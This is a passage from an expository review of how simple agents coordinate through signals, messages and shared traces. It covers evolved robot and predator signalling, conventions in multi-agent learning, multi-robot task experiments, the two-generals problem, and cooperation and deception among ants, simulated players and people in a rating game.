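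So messages are not necessary for surrounding the prey. But the evolved predators with a message board were faster than all the hand-written ones, including a set that counted the prey's steps in one direction and aimed ahead of it. Neither study varied the goal, the prey's behaviour, the memory and the mix of controllers separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the disagreement.

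### When signals evolve

Simulated agents can evolve signals in tasks where one agent needs information that it cannot get from its surroundings but another agent has.

Around 1990 Bruce MacLennan gave each of his agents a situation that the others could not see, and a shared variable in which any of them could write a symbol. Agents earned credit when one responded correctly to another's situation, and consistent uses of the symbols evolved. Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer simulated blind males that had to find immobile, sighted females to mate. The females evolved signals that guided the males to them.

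Rawal and colleagues set up their first experiment in a similar way. One predator could see but not move, and the other could move but not see. They swapped roles halfway through each trial. The sighted predator could send a number at every step, and the pair evolved just two commands, such as "down" and "left". These are enough to reach a stationary prey from anywhere on a wrapped grid.

All these agents had a dedicated signalling channel. In 2001 Matt Quinn objected that such models cannot explain how signalling begins, and he removed the channel. His two simulated robots had wheels and short-range distance sensors, and they had to move off together without colliding or losing each other. Their controllers were identical, so the robots needed a way to settle which would lead. Early in evolution, they acquired ways of approaching each other that were useful in themselves. Later, one robot's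 approach also came to signal to the other which role to take.

Signals do not evolve just because agents could use them. Reggia, Schulz and colleagues studied this in about 11,000 simulation runs in *Conditions Enabling the Evolution of Inter-Agent Signaling in an Artificial World*. Their agents searched for food and fled from predators on a 60-by-60 grid. They could see three cells ahead and hear calls from up to six cells away. Two genes determined whether an agent used food calls and alarm calls, and the first generation used neither. Any call could attract predators, and a food call also brought competitors. If calls made no difference, mutation alone would bring the share of agents using each kind of call to half.

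Calling evolved only when the agents lived close enough together to hear one another. In a world with 20 predators and eight rich food sites, populations of 50 or fewer did not evolve more calling than chance would produce. In populations of 100 or more, about 90% of the agents used both calls. When parents mated with neighbours and their young stayed nearby, calling spread even among 25 agents, because callers then lived near other callers.

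Food calls spread when food was hard to find but plentiful once found. With eight sites of at least 100 units each, nearly every agent called. With eight sites of 10 units each, only 32% did, because a caller attracted rivals to a meal too small to share. When agents mated locally, that share rose to 89%, since a caller's neighbours were often callers too.

The share of agents that used alarm calls depended on how the simulation chose parents. It was 95% when survival alone counted, but 4% when the researchers picked the two best-fed out of every ten candidates. Agents with alarm calls were less likely to be eaten, but they spent more time fleeing and less time feeding.

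In Reggia and colleagues' agents, the same gene made an agent respond to a call and give that call, so no agent could cheat by benefiting from others' calls while staying silent. This assumption often fails when senders and receivers compete.

### Roles fitted to familiar partners

Coevolved roles depend on conventions, which are choices that work only because everyone in the team makes the matching choice. The chasers drive the prey north rather than east only because their blocker waits in the right place for it. Another run could settle on a horizontal chase that works just as well. A northward chaser from one run and a blocker from a run that hunts eastward could each be excellent and still fail together. The carts that read crumbs in opposite ways had the same problem.

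Yong and Miikkulainen compare their silent teams to a well-trained football team whose players know what to expect of one another. The broadcasting predators are more like players in a casual game, who must watch each other but could perhaps play with many different people. The experiments did not mix predators from different runs to test this.

The way an algorithm scores partners can make this dependence stronger or weaker. Suppose one controller scores 0.9 with a single partner and 0.1 with nine others, while another scores 0.5 with all ten. Averaging favours the second controller, by 0.5 to 0.18, but counting only the best score favours the first. Rahman and Jain, in *Evolving Cooperative Communicative Behaviour*, counted only the best score because they wanted pairs that were attuned to each other. In their student project, silent pairs evolved fastest, but pairs that could ask for each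 other's position eventually did best. Rahman and Jain ran the experiment only twice.

Averaging only partly solves the problem because the partners all come from the same run. As the populations settle on one convention, fewer partners follow any other.

Evolved codes are also conventions. In Rawal and colleagues' first experiment, the two predators took turns as sender and receiver but used a different code in each direction. In a second experiment, one sighted predator guided two blind ones through separate channels, and the researchers swapped the blind predators' networks once in every episode, so each network had to understand both channels. This swapping led to a common code instead of private ones, and the two networks responded to it identically even though their weights were completely different.

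Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, has the same difficulty. Agents often train by playing with copies of themselves, which automatically share all their conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained this way scored close to the maximum of 25 with their own copies, but some scored only a few points with partners from a separate training run. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues found a similar drop when agents trained with copies had to cook with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Agents trained with a model of human players did better.

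In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues used a simple game to explain the failure. Two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both get its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine, and together they get 1. Two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever with a probability of 1/9, so they get about 0.11 on average. A player who expects a stranger should choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one whose reward differs from the others.

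Hu and colleagues developed a method for training agents to do this, called other-play. During training, the program randomly relabels the nine equal levers for one of the players, so no convention about them can form and both agents learn to pull the tenth. The programmer has to know in advance which choices are interchangeable. Other methods train an agent with many partners from different runs and at different levels of skill, which is a larger version of swapping the predators' networks. An agent trained this way can still fail with a partner unlike any it trained with.

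A person who joins a new team usually watches for a while and then adapts. A strictly reactive agent cannot do this because it has no memory. Its only clues to a partner's convention are what the partner is doing now and any traces the partner has left.

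## Which tasks gain from messages

Yong and Miikkulainen's predators evolved faster without messages, while Jim and Giles's needed a message board to reliably catch prey that ran in a straight line. The two teams differed in so many ways that we can't tell which kinds of task need messages. A cleaner experiment gives the same robots several tasks and, within each task, varies only what they can tell one another. The robots should also share one goal, so that none gains by staying silent or misleading the rest.

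### One bit or a location

Balch and Arkin (1994), in *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, simulated teams of one to five robots on three tasks, in a field 64 feet square with obstacles covering about 15% of it. In foraging, the robots searched for items and carried them to a base. In "consuming", they worked on each item where it lay, like a crew cleaning up a toxic spill. In grazing, they had to cover the ground, as a lawnmower does. Heavier items took longer to carry or process, and robots could share the work.

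Each reactive robot had three states: wandering, approaching work it had found, and doing the work. It could sense items, obstacles and other robots up to 20 feet away. Without communication, robots relied on their own senses. At the next level of communication, each robot showed the others one bit indicating whether it was wandering or had found work. A wandering robot then followed a busy one until it could sense the work itself. At the highest level, a busy robot broadcast the location of its work and the others went straight there. These messages carried 100 feet, more than the diagonal of the field.

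For each combination of team size and amount of work, Balch and Arkin averaged the completion time over 30 random layouts. They counted any run that had not finished after 8,000 steps as taking 8,000 steps. The table shows the improvement over teams that sent no messages.

| Task | What robots broadcast | Average | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | One bit | 16% | 66% | −5% |
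| Foraging | Location | 19% | 59% | −7% |
| Consuming | One bit | 10% | 46% | −9% |
| Consuming | Location | 6% | 44% | −16% |
| Grazing | One bit | 1% | 19% | 0% |
| Grazing | Location | 1% | 19% | 0% |

A robot that finds an item at one end of the field leaves no trace that a robot at the other end can sense, so foraging and consuming teams benefit from messages. But broadcasting an item's location helped little more than showing a single bit for whether a robot was busy, and in one combination consuming teams that broadcast locations did 30% worse than teams that showed only the bit. A busy robot is usually beside its item or on its way there, so a robot that follows it soon comes within 20 feet of the item and senses it.

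In a test with two real robots, Ren and Stimpy, the experimenters put an item within Stimpy's range and just outside Ren's. Without messages, Ren wandered to the other side of the laboratory and found the item only later. With the bit, it followed Stimpy in a curve, and with the location, it drove straight to the item.

Balch and Arkin don't explain why messages sometimes slowed a team down. One likely cause is that robots stop searching when they join another robot at its item, so the team finds the remaining items later.

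In grazing, any robot near a mown strip can detect that the ground there is done. Balch and Arkin conclude that such a trace makes messages unnecessary. They could not compare grazing with and without the trace, because a robot cannot graze without leaving a strip. The messages were also badly suited to grazing, because they sent a robot to a place where another was already working. A grazing robot would benefit more from learning about a patch that no other robot is heading for. The experiment therefore shows that these particular messages did not help, most plausibly because of the strip.

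### When news is worth having

Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *The Effect of Environmental Structure on the Utility of Communication*, keep the task the same and vary the layout of the food. Simulated agents leave a hive to look for food, bring back any surplus, and reproduce when the hive's store is large enough. Each agent remembers where it last fed, so it has slightly more memory than a strictly reactive agent. In some runs, agents that return with food broadcast where they found it to any others near the hive, which go there if they have no closer target.

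Food appeared either one item at a time in random places or in clusters of 320 items, with the same total amount on average. Schermerhorn and Scheutz ran 40 simulations for each combination of layout, food quality and agent type, and counted the agents alive at the end. When the food was clustered and rich, populations that shared food locations grew larger than silent ones, and their advantage increased with food quality. When the food was scattered, sharing made little difference, and at low quality the silent populations did slightly better.

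An agent that has just eaten a lone item has nothing useful to report, but a cluster of 320 items is worth reporting because it can feed many others. In work by Anna Dornhaus and Lars Chittka, cited by Schermerhorn and Scheutz, honeybees that could no longer share reliable directions gathered less nectar in a tropical habitat, where flowers grow in clusters, but just as much in temperate habitats. In Reggia's simulations, food calls likewise spread only where a find was big enough to share.

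### Two robots for one stick

Foraging robots can work alone, and messages only make them faster. Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, in *Collaboration through the exploitation of local interactions in autonomous collective robotics*, gave small robots a task that none could do alone. Four sticks stood in holes in a round arena 80 centimetres across. A robot could pull a stick only halfway out. It then held the stick and waited for another robot to grip it from the opposite side and pull it the rest of the way out. If no other robot came within a fixed time, it let go and moved on.

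The half-raised stick is a poor trace because a robot could detect a stick only from about six centimetres away, and the work was lost when the holder let go. The two robots therefore have to be at the stick at the same time. A ratchet that kept the stick up would make this an ordinary stigmergic task, since the next robot could arrive at any time.

The best waiting time depended on the number of robots. With more robots than sticks, waiting as long as necessary worked best, because some robot was always free to help. With fewer, long waits were harmful. The probabilities in Ijspeert and colleagues' model show why. At each step, a searching robot finds any particular free stick with probability 0.0256, but a held stick with only 35% of that probability, because it has to approach from the right side. If there are two robots and four sticks, and one robot is holding a stick, the other has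 a 0.077 chance (3 × 0.0256) of gripping one of the three free sticks and a 0.009 chance of finding its partner's stick. About nine times in ten, it grips a free stick first. If both robots then waited forever, they would stay at different sticks and never pull out another.

Two robots with the same waiting time did best when each waited about 30 seconds. When Ijspeert and colleagues gave one robot a waiting time of 5 seconds and the other 500, the simulated pair pulled out sticks about 50% faster. The robot with the longer waiting time stayed at its stick while the other kept moving until it found that stick. A single trial with real robots gave a similar gain for two robots but no significant gain for three or four.

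They then let a robot holding a stick send an infrared signal in a 60-degree cone in front of it, and searching robots steered towards the source. The cone also brought helpers in from the side where they could grip the stick. In simulation, this nearly doubled the rate for small groups, and three robots with the signal did about as well as four without it. The researchers did not try the signal on real robots. Their faster probabilistic model predicts that with more than nine robots the signal would do harm, because every searching robot within the cone heads for the same signal and they get in one another's way. They had to adjust two of the model's probabilities by hand to fit the signalling simulations, so the figure of nine is a rough guide.

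### Identical agents make identical moves

Stick pulling is hard for identical robots because of symmetry. Robots with the same rule, internal state and view of their surroundings can keep making the same moves forever. For example, if two such robots reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge at the same moment, both will wait if their rule is to wait while another robot is in sight, and they will meet in the middle if their rule is to go.

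When two robots behave identically and one must go while the other waits, neither traces nor messages help. Each robot leaves the same trace or sends the same message as the other, so neither can tell which should go, and the robots need some difference between them to decide.

Chance can create a difference between the two robots. If each tosses a coin to decide whether to go, there is a one-half chance that exactly one goes, so they need two attempts on average. A designer can also build in a difference, such as the unequal waiting times. Order of arrival can also separate them, because if one robot gets to the bridge slightly earlier and leaves a mark, the other finds the mark and waits. This is why traces coordinate identical agents well when the agents act one after another. The blockchain contract that gave its task to one of several claimants worked the same way, because the ledger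 accepted their claims in some order.

Once one robot's situation differs from the others', messages can help them take different roles. The robot that happens to find a stick becomes the caller, and the others become helpers. But the helpers are still identical to one another and receive the same signal, so they all come. To limit how many come, they would need a further rule, perhaps that only the nearest robot answers, and a robot can't apply that rule unless it can find out how far away the others are.

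### Steps in a fixed order

Jones and Matarić, in *Toward a Multi-Robot Coordination Formalism* (2004), study tasks whose steps must follow a fixed order. Their robots had to add six coloured bricks to a small starting structure. At any time, a robot could see only the colours of two neighbouring bricks and whether they stood in line or formed a corner. Placing a single brick out of order counted as failure.

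Suppose a robot should place a green brick when it sees a certain view at step 4. If it can also see this view at step 2, when a green brick would be wrong, a robot with neither memory nor messages will sometimes place the brick too early. This is another example of perceptual aliasing. In simulations with eight such robots, 0.9% of runs were correct.

Memory can fix some of these cases. The designer looks for another view that is possible only after step 2, and the robot waits until it has seen that view before placing the green brick. One of the rules that Jones and Matarić generated lets a robot put a yellow brick beside a blue and a red one only if it has already seen a yellow brick next to a blue one. When the robots had six internal states, 31.5% of 300 runs were correct. Some of the remaining failures came from errors in sensing and movement, which memory could not prevent.

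Memory fails when the same view can also return later. Suppose the view for the green brick also appears at step 6, when the brick would again be wrong. Before placing the brick, a robot would have to know that step 5 has not happened yet. But if it has seen no sign of step 5, either no robot has taken that step or this robot has not been round to that side of the structure. Jones and Matarić point out that internal states can record what a robot has observed but not what it has failed to observe. A message from the robot that took step 5 could resolve the uncertainty, if it arrived. Jones and Matarić developed a separate method for robots with messages and no memory, but they did not compare it with the memory method on this task.

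A designer can often avoid the problem by leaving the order open. *Distributed construction by mobile robots with enhanced building blocks* (Werfel, Bar-Yam and colleagues, 2006) reports that one fixed set of local rules lets robots build any solid two-dimensional shape, even from identical, inert blocks. *A Formal Modular Synthesis Approach for the Coordination of 3-D Robotic Construction* (2025) takes a similar approach to three-dimensional structures. Each robot's controller forbids only the actions that would break the specification, so the robots can do anything else in any order.

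Information about distant parts of the structure still makes the work faster. Werfel's group compared inert blocks with labelled blocks, blocks that robots could relabel, and blocks that could compute and pass messages to their neighbours. With communicating blocks, a robot at any point on the edge can learn what is missing on the far side. In *Construction by Robot Swarms Using Extended Stigmergy* (Werfel, Bar-Yam and Nagpal, 2005), the robots remain simple and the blocks pass the messages.

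### Acting at the same moment

A helper that arrives at the stick a few seconds late still finds the other robot waiting, but some tasks allow no such delay. Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse an old puzzle about two generals camped on separate hills in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. The generals win if they attack together, but one who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

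General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. Even if the messenger gets through, A does not know this, so B sends him back with a confirmation. But B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan works after *k* + 1 deliveries but none works after *k*. Whoever sends the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the receiver has to attack even if that message is lost. So *k* deliveries would have been enough, which is a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is a plan that works with no messages, but then B has never heard of the plan.

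Halpern and Moses express the result in terms of knowledge. In their definition, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation the agent can't tell apart from its present one. Knowing in this sense requires no reasoning, so the definition applies to reactive agents as well as to generals. An agent doesn't know a fact if the fact is false in some situation that looks the same to it, as can happen in perceptual aliasing. The generals need common knowledge of the attack to be sure of attacking together. Both must know of it, both must know that both know, and so on without end, but each delivered message adds only one level.

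Certainty is a very strict requirement. If each messenger gets through nine times in ten, A can send three at once with the same order and attack at dawn regardless. If B obeys any order that arrives, A will attack alone only once in a thousand attempts. That risk would be acceptable for most robots, but sending more messengers never reduces it to zero.

If messages always arrive but take an uncertain time, the generals can succeed. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes a version in which A learns at noon that conditions are right for an attack at sunset. Each general needs an hour to prepare, and the messenger takes between one and two hours. A starts preparing when he sends the messenger and B when the messenger arrives, so both are ready in time. By the usual definition, they do not have common knowledge of the conditions until sunset, which is too late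 to prepare, because they learn of them at different times. The paper proposes a definition based on what each general knows at a particular event, such as sending or receiving the message, and by this definition they have common knowledge in time. The message informs B of the attack, and both generals start when they see the sunset.

A shared medium can do even better if every agent always sees all of it. Halpern and Moses note that when several processors base their knowledge on one common memory, whatever one of them knows is immediately common knowledge. A pebble lacks this advantage if an agent has to walk to it.

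### A criterion and its test

In these experiments, messages help when an agent needs information it cannot see from where it stands, or needs it before any trace exists.

| Task | What the agent needs to know | Can it sense this on the spot? | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging and consuming | Where another robot has found an item | Not beyond 20 feet | Average gain of 6% to 19% |
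| Grazing | Which ground is done | Yes, from the strips | Average gain of 1% |
| Clustered food | Where the cluster is | Not from the hive | Clear gain when the food is rich |
| Scattered food | Where an item has appeared | Not from the hive | Little effect or a slight loss |
| Sticks, few robots | Which stick another robot is holding | Not beyond a few centimetres | Rate nearly doubles |
| Sticks, more than nine robots | The same | Not beyond a few centimetres | Predicted loss |
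| Bricks in a fixed order | Which steps others have taken | Only in part | Not tested |
| Coordinated attack | Whether the other general will attack | No, since there is no trace yet | Necessary, but never enough for certainty |

The criterion also fits the evolved predators, which managed without messages when the prey's own path showed them roughly what their teammates were doing.

The table has two clear exceptions, scattered food and crowds of robots around a stick. In both, a message supplies information that an agent lacks, yet it does not help. A message about a single food item is out of date once the finder has eaten it. A call for help at a stick is accurate, but it reaches too many robots at once. So the criterion identifies where messages can help, but whether they do also depends on how long the information stays true and whether the receivers would all respond in the same way.

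A robot can also get the missing information from the structure, as with Werfel's blocks, or sometimes from its own memory, as in the brick task, rather than from another agent.

The criterion comes from these experiments, so its fit with them is weak evidence. A better test would be to use it to predict the result of a new task. Balch and Arkin give both mowing and sowing seed as examples of grazing. A mown strip looks different from long grass, but a sown strip may look just like bare ground once the seed is under the soil. If so, robots that sow should gain from telling one another where they have been, even though the same robots gained almost nothing from messages in the grazing experiments.

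## Traces among agents with conflicting interests

The robots in the last section shared one goal, but ants from rival colonies do not, and neither do sellers on a website. Traces still coordinate rivals when they all want the trace to be accurate. For example, a fox's scent mark lets both the fox and a stranger avoid a fight. But an agent that marks food for others may lose some of it, and an agent that follows a false mark wastes a trip.

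### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study such conflicts with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Two foragers who can mark their finds for each other are in the same position if a mark helps the reader more than it hurts the finder. Each does best by reading the other's marks and leaving none.

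Nowak and Sigmund (1988) explain in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma* how repetition changes this. If the players know how many rounds they will play, defecting is the better choice in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, cooperating can be the better choice. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won the computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a steady cooperator earns 3 points per round, or 3*n* in a game that lasts *n* rounds on average. A steady defector earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of *n* + 4. Cooperating is therefore better if the game lasts more than two rounds on average. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The evolution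 of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can get started among defectors and resist them once it is established.

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, however. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting.

### Reactive strategies

Nowak and Sigmund therefore studied players who respond with probabilities. A reactive strategy is a pair (p, q). The player cooperates with probability p if the other cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the other defected. Always defecting is (0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). "Reactive" has a narrower meaning here than in "reactive agent", because the player responds only to the other's last move, which takes one bit of memory to store.

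Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. The difference r = p − q measures how much a player's behaviour depends on the other's. With it, we can calculate how often two players cooperate in the long run. Suppose player 1 cooperates in a share c1 of the rounds and player 2 in a share c2. Player 1 cooperates with probability p1 after the rounds in which player 2 cooperated and with probability q1 after the others:

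c1 = p1 · c2 + q1 · (1 − c2) = q1 + r1 · c2

For the same reason, c2 = q2 + r2 · c1. Substituting this for c2 gives c1 = q1 + r1 q2 + r1 r2 c1, and therefore

c1 = (q1 + r1 q2) / (1 − r1 r2)

If both players use the same strategy, this simplifies to c = q / (q + (1 − p)). Since 1 − p is the chance that a player lapses after the other has cooperated, c depends on how readily players forgive compared with how often they lapse.

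Two players who use tit-for-tat with a 1% error rate, (0.99, 0.01), have r = 0.98 and cooperate in 0.01 / 0.02, or half, of the rounds. They do no better than by tossing coins, because they forgive a defection as rarely as they lapse into one. With (0.99, 1/3), a form of generous tit-for-tat, they cooperate in 0.333 / 0.343, or about 97%, of the rounds. They are just as likely to lapse after a cooperative move, but a chain of retaliation lasts three moves on average instead of 100.

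### How the strategies evolve

The formula also gives the payoffs. Each move responds to the other player's previous one, so in the long run the two moves in the same round are independent, and we can calculate the payoffs from c1 and c2 alone. The table shows the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left.

| | Against defectors (0.01, 0.01) | Against tit-for-tat (0.99, 0.01) | Against generous tit-for-tat (0.99, 1/3) |
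|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.35 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.70 | 2.92 | 2.97 |

A generous player among defectors earns 0.70 while the defectors earn 1.03, so generosity cannot spread among them. Tit-for-tat loses almost nothing to defectors, and a few tit-for-tat players who meet one another often enough do better than the defectors around them. Once tit-for-tat is common, generous players earn 2.92 against it while it earns 2.25 against itself, so they take over. Defectors cannot then return, because they would earn 2.35 while the generous players earn 2.97. But if the population forgave half of all defections, a defector would earn 3.00 and the others 2.98, so defectors could spread again.

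Nowak and Sigmund simulated this kind of evolution in 1992. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, they started with equal numbers of 100 strategies, each with p and q chosen at random. Wolfe and Plotkin report that the populations usually ended up always defecting. Occasionally, generous tit-for-tat replaced tit-for-tat and then kept defectors out. When Imhof and Nowak later added mutation, the cooperation did not last, and the population alternated between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

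Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who learned instead of copying successful strategies. After each step, every player shifted its own p and q in the direction that would most increase its payoff. Cooperating more often directly lowers a player's payoff, but it also makes the partner cooperate more, in proportion to the partner's r. If a player gives up half as much by cooperating as the other player gains, cooperating raises its payoff only against partners whose r is above one half. When all players learned at the same rate, everyone ended up defecting. When the rates varied, the population reached generous tit-for-tat. Forgiveness collapsed first in both cases, but with varied rates the slow learners still had a high p at that point, so cooperating with them raised a player's payoff.

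### Knowing whom to repay

Reciprocity works only if the players meet again and can recognise each other. Gärdenfors (2007), in *The Cognitive and Communicative Demands of Cooperation*, says that tit-for-tat requires at least recognition of the partner and memory of earlier outcomes. He also cites Stephens and Hauser's argument that reciprocity is rare among animals because they value later rewards too little, cannot compare what they gave with what they got, or cannot keep track of several partners.

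Even people find it difficult to remember past interactions accurately (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*). A reactive player needs one bit of memory for each partner, so the largest controllers that Klyubin's group evolved could keep track of three partners. A strategy that responds to a partner's last *n* moves, like those in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, needs up to *n* bits for each partner.

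A player who cannot tell partners apart will reward and punish the wrong ones. If it responds to whatever the last player did, a defector can harm it and leave, and the next player suffers the retaliation. When the next player is drawn at random from a crowd of 100, that player is the defector only about once in 100 times. A milder form of this problem occurs when a player's games with different partners affect one another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, conclude that reciprocity then needs more forgiveness.

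### Marks that anyone can read or lay

An agent that leaves an anonymous trace usually does not know who will read it, and the reader does not know who left it. A forager can follow every trail and never lay one. The others could retaliate only by laying fewer trails, which would hurt honest foragers as much as the free-rider. A single free-rider does the others little harm if following a trail does not use it up, but there may be too little food at the end of the trail to share, as with the food calls in Reggia's simulations.

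An agent can also lay a false trail. *Hacking the Colony* (2022) simulates an ant colony in which "detractors" lay misleading scent and honest ants respond with a second, cautionary scent. The defence is especially hard in one simulation, where half the ants are detractors and their scent never evaporates, so only the honest ants have to renew their trails. The cautionary scent is also anonymous, so a more cunning detractor could put it on good trails.

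### Ants that follow other ants' trails

Real ants can sense the trails of other species. *Ants Sense, and Follow, Trail Pheromones of Ant Community Members* tested three species that live side by side in British Columbia: the black garden ant *Lasius niger*, the carpenter ant *Camponotus modoc* and *Myrmica rubra*. Each could sense the trail scents of the other two. *Lasius niger* followed a synthetic blend of six species' scents further than its own scent alone, while carpenter ants followed both about equally far. The researchers think that *Lasius niger* eavesdrops and may learn where other species have found food. But the ants followed a laboratory blend that included their own scent, so the test does not show that they gain food this way in the wild.

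*Extensive Field Observations Throw Light on the Evolution of Mimicry* reports that nine species of *Camponotus* and *Colobopsis* at least occasionally follow the trails of *Crematogaster* ants. Some, such as *Camponotus lateralis*, do so commonly, and others rarely. *Mutual Use of Trail-Following Chemical Cues by a Termite Host* reports that the termite *Constrictotermes cyphergaster* and *Inquilinitermes microcerus*, a termite species that lodges in its nest, use each other's trail cues.

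An ant can follow another species' trail without having evolved to exploit that species. *The Trail Pheromone of the Venomous Samsum Ant, Pachycondyla sennaarensis* describes an older experiment with a trail made from the poison gland of the ant *Daceton*. *Daceton* workers ignored the trail, but several leafcutter ants followed it strongly. The leafcutters probably had no adaptation for exploiting *Daceton*, and may have responded only to a chemical that both species happen to produce.

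Shared trails need not lead to conflict. Colonies of the tropical tree ant *Cephalotes goniodontus* can live as little as 16 metres apart, while their trail networks extend 100 metres or more. According to *Colony life history of the tropical arboreal ant, Cephalotes goniodontus*, neighbouring colonies may use the same trails year after year, yet six years of detailed mapping recorded no aggression.

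### Ratings with and without a prize

People also leave traces for one another, and experimenters can vary how much their interests conflict. Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2023) varied this in *Cooperation and deception through stigmergic interactions in human groups*, with 175 participants, mostly students in Toulouse. Groups of five searched a grid of 15 by 15 cells, each of which hid a number from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells and gave each a rating of up to five stars. The whole group then saw the grid recoloured, with the cells that had the largest share of all the stars so far shown darkest. The players could not talk or see who had rated what, so the colours were anonymous marker traces, and they never faded.

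In the version without competition, each of the 75 players received €10 whatever they did. In the competitive version, each of the 100 players scored the value of every cell they opened, even if they had opened it before. The experimenters ranked ten players from two groups by total score and paid €20 to the first, €15 to the second and third, and €10 to the rest. Ratings did not affect a player's own score, but an honest rating could help a rival.

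Without competition, players gave the lowest cells about one star and the highest about 4.3. With competition, the lowest cells got about 2.5 stars and everything above a value of 25 got about 1.5. The researchers sorted players by how their ratings changed with a cell's value:

| | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators, who rated good cells higher | 84% | 13% |
| Neutrals, who rated all cells much the same | 13% | 49% |
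| Defectors, who rated good cells lower | 3% | 38% |

The defectors understood the task, because they rated cells honestly in the two games that every player first played alone, with only their own marks as a guide. Defecting also helped them, since they were more likely than others to have the best score in their group. However, the experimenters ran the two versions a year apart with different people, so we can't be certain that the prize alone caused the difference.

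Without competition, groups found the best cells more often than random search would have. With competition, they found them less often, mostly because players kept returning to good cells they already knew instead of exploring. By the last round, a player reopened the best cell from the previous round 93% of the time. Players relied more on their own memory and less on the colours.

Even so, the colours remained somewhat useful. Neutrals returned to good cells too, and each visit usually added stars, so those cells grew darker even though the neutrals' ratings did not depend on value. In simulations with a model fitted to the players' behaviour, even groups of only defectors gained a little from the marks if they gave enough stars. Players lose nothing by giving a false rating, but each visit uses one of only three moves in a round, and no player would waste many moves on bad cells just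 to mislead the others.

Bassanetti and colleagues also used the model to find the best strategies for simulated players. Five identical players who maximised their score rated only very good cells and reached 67% of the maximum, compared with 40% for the people in the competitive version. A single player who maximised its own score among four typical players became a free-rider and gave no stars. A single player who tried to finish as high as possible in the ranking became a defector and gave false information.

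In a later experiment with the same game, 115 people each played with four computer programs, believing they were other people. People scored 56% of the maximum when all four programs rated like collaborators and 31% when all four rated like defectors. But people gave deceptive ratings more often when more of the programs collaborated. When most of the programs defected, people moved towards honest or neutral ratings, perhaps to keep some useful marks for themselves. Each condition had only 10 to 20 people.

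### Keeping marks honest

One defence is to rely on marks that take a lot of effort to fake. Gärdenfors mentions the biologist Amotz Zahavi's point that the markers a group uses to recognise its members should be hard to fake, or free-riders will get in. A mark is credible if an agent would lose more than it could gain by faking it. Work traces often meet this condition, because an agent can't fake a half-built wall without building half a wall. The visits in the Toulouse game had some of the same credibility. But marks that take a lot of effort are slow to make, and much of the appeal of scent is that an ant can lay it while walking home. Making marks hard to fake also doesn't stop free-riders who only read them.

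Marks can instead identify their author. A reader could then respond to each author as a reactive strategy responds to a partner, trusting those whose last mark was accurate and ignoring the others, perhaps with some forgiveness for mistakes. This restores the conditions for reciprocity, but only if readers can remember every author, signatures can't be copied, and authors can't start again under a new name. Signed marks still don't show who has read them, so they expose liars better than free-riders. If agents can tell one another who cheated, they don't all need to have met the cheat, but they do need a way to refer to an agent that is absent.

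Zambonelli, Bergenti and colleagues (2024) tried marking places instead of agents in *Islands of cooperation emerge by stigmergic interactions in iterated spatial games*. Their simulated agents wandered a 91 by 91 grid and played the prisoner's dilemma with those they met. After meeting a cooperator, a "stigmergic" agent left scent on the spot. These agents moved towards stronger scent and cooperated wherever they smelled any. They shared the grid with 200 defectors, 200 agents that chose at random and 200 that copied the last move of whichever agent they had met before.

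With only 20 stigmergic agents, the scent evaporated before others found it. Once there were enough, they gathered in "islands of cooperation" and earned more than any other type. Defectors who passed through earned a little extra, but still less than the stigmergic agents.

This shows that an anonymous mark can sustain cooperation among agents that don't recognise one another. It worked partly because the defectors could neither follow the scent nor lay it. A defector that tracked the scent to an island would earn 5 from each cooperator it met, while the residents earn 3 from one another. If many defectors came, fewer meetings would leave scent and the island would shrink for cooperators and defectors alike. The strategies were also fixed, so the experiment could not test whether stigmergic agents would learn to defect.

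Kinship removes much of the conflict. As Gärdenfors explains, a game can be a prisoner's dilemma for individuals but not for their genes. Suppose a player values each point its partner gets as much as *g* points of its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*g* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *g* is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*g* and defecting is worth 1 + *g*, so cooperating is better when *g* is above 1/4. Worker ants whose mother mated once share three quarters of their genes by descent, so with *g* = 3/4 they do best by cooperating whatever the partner does. With *g* = 1/2, as for full siblings in most animals, a player still does better to defect against a cooperator.

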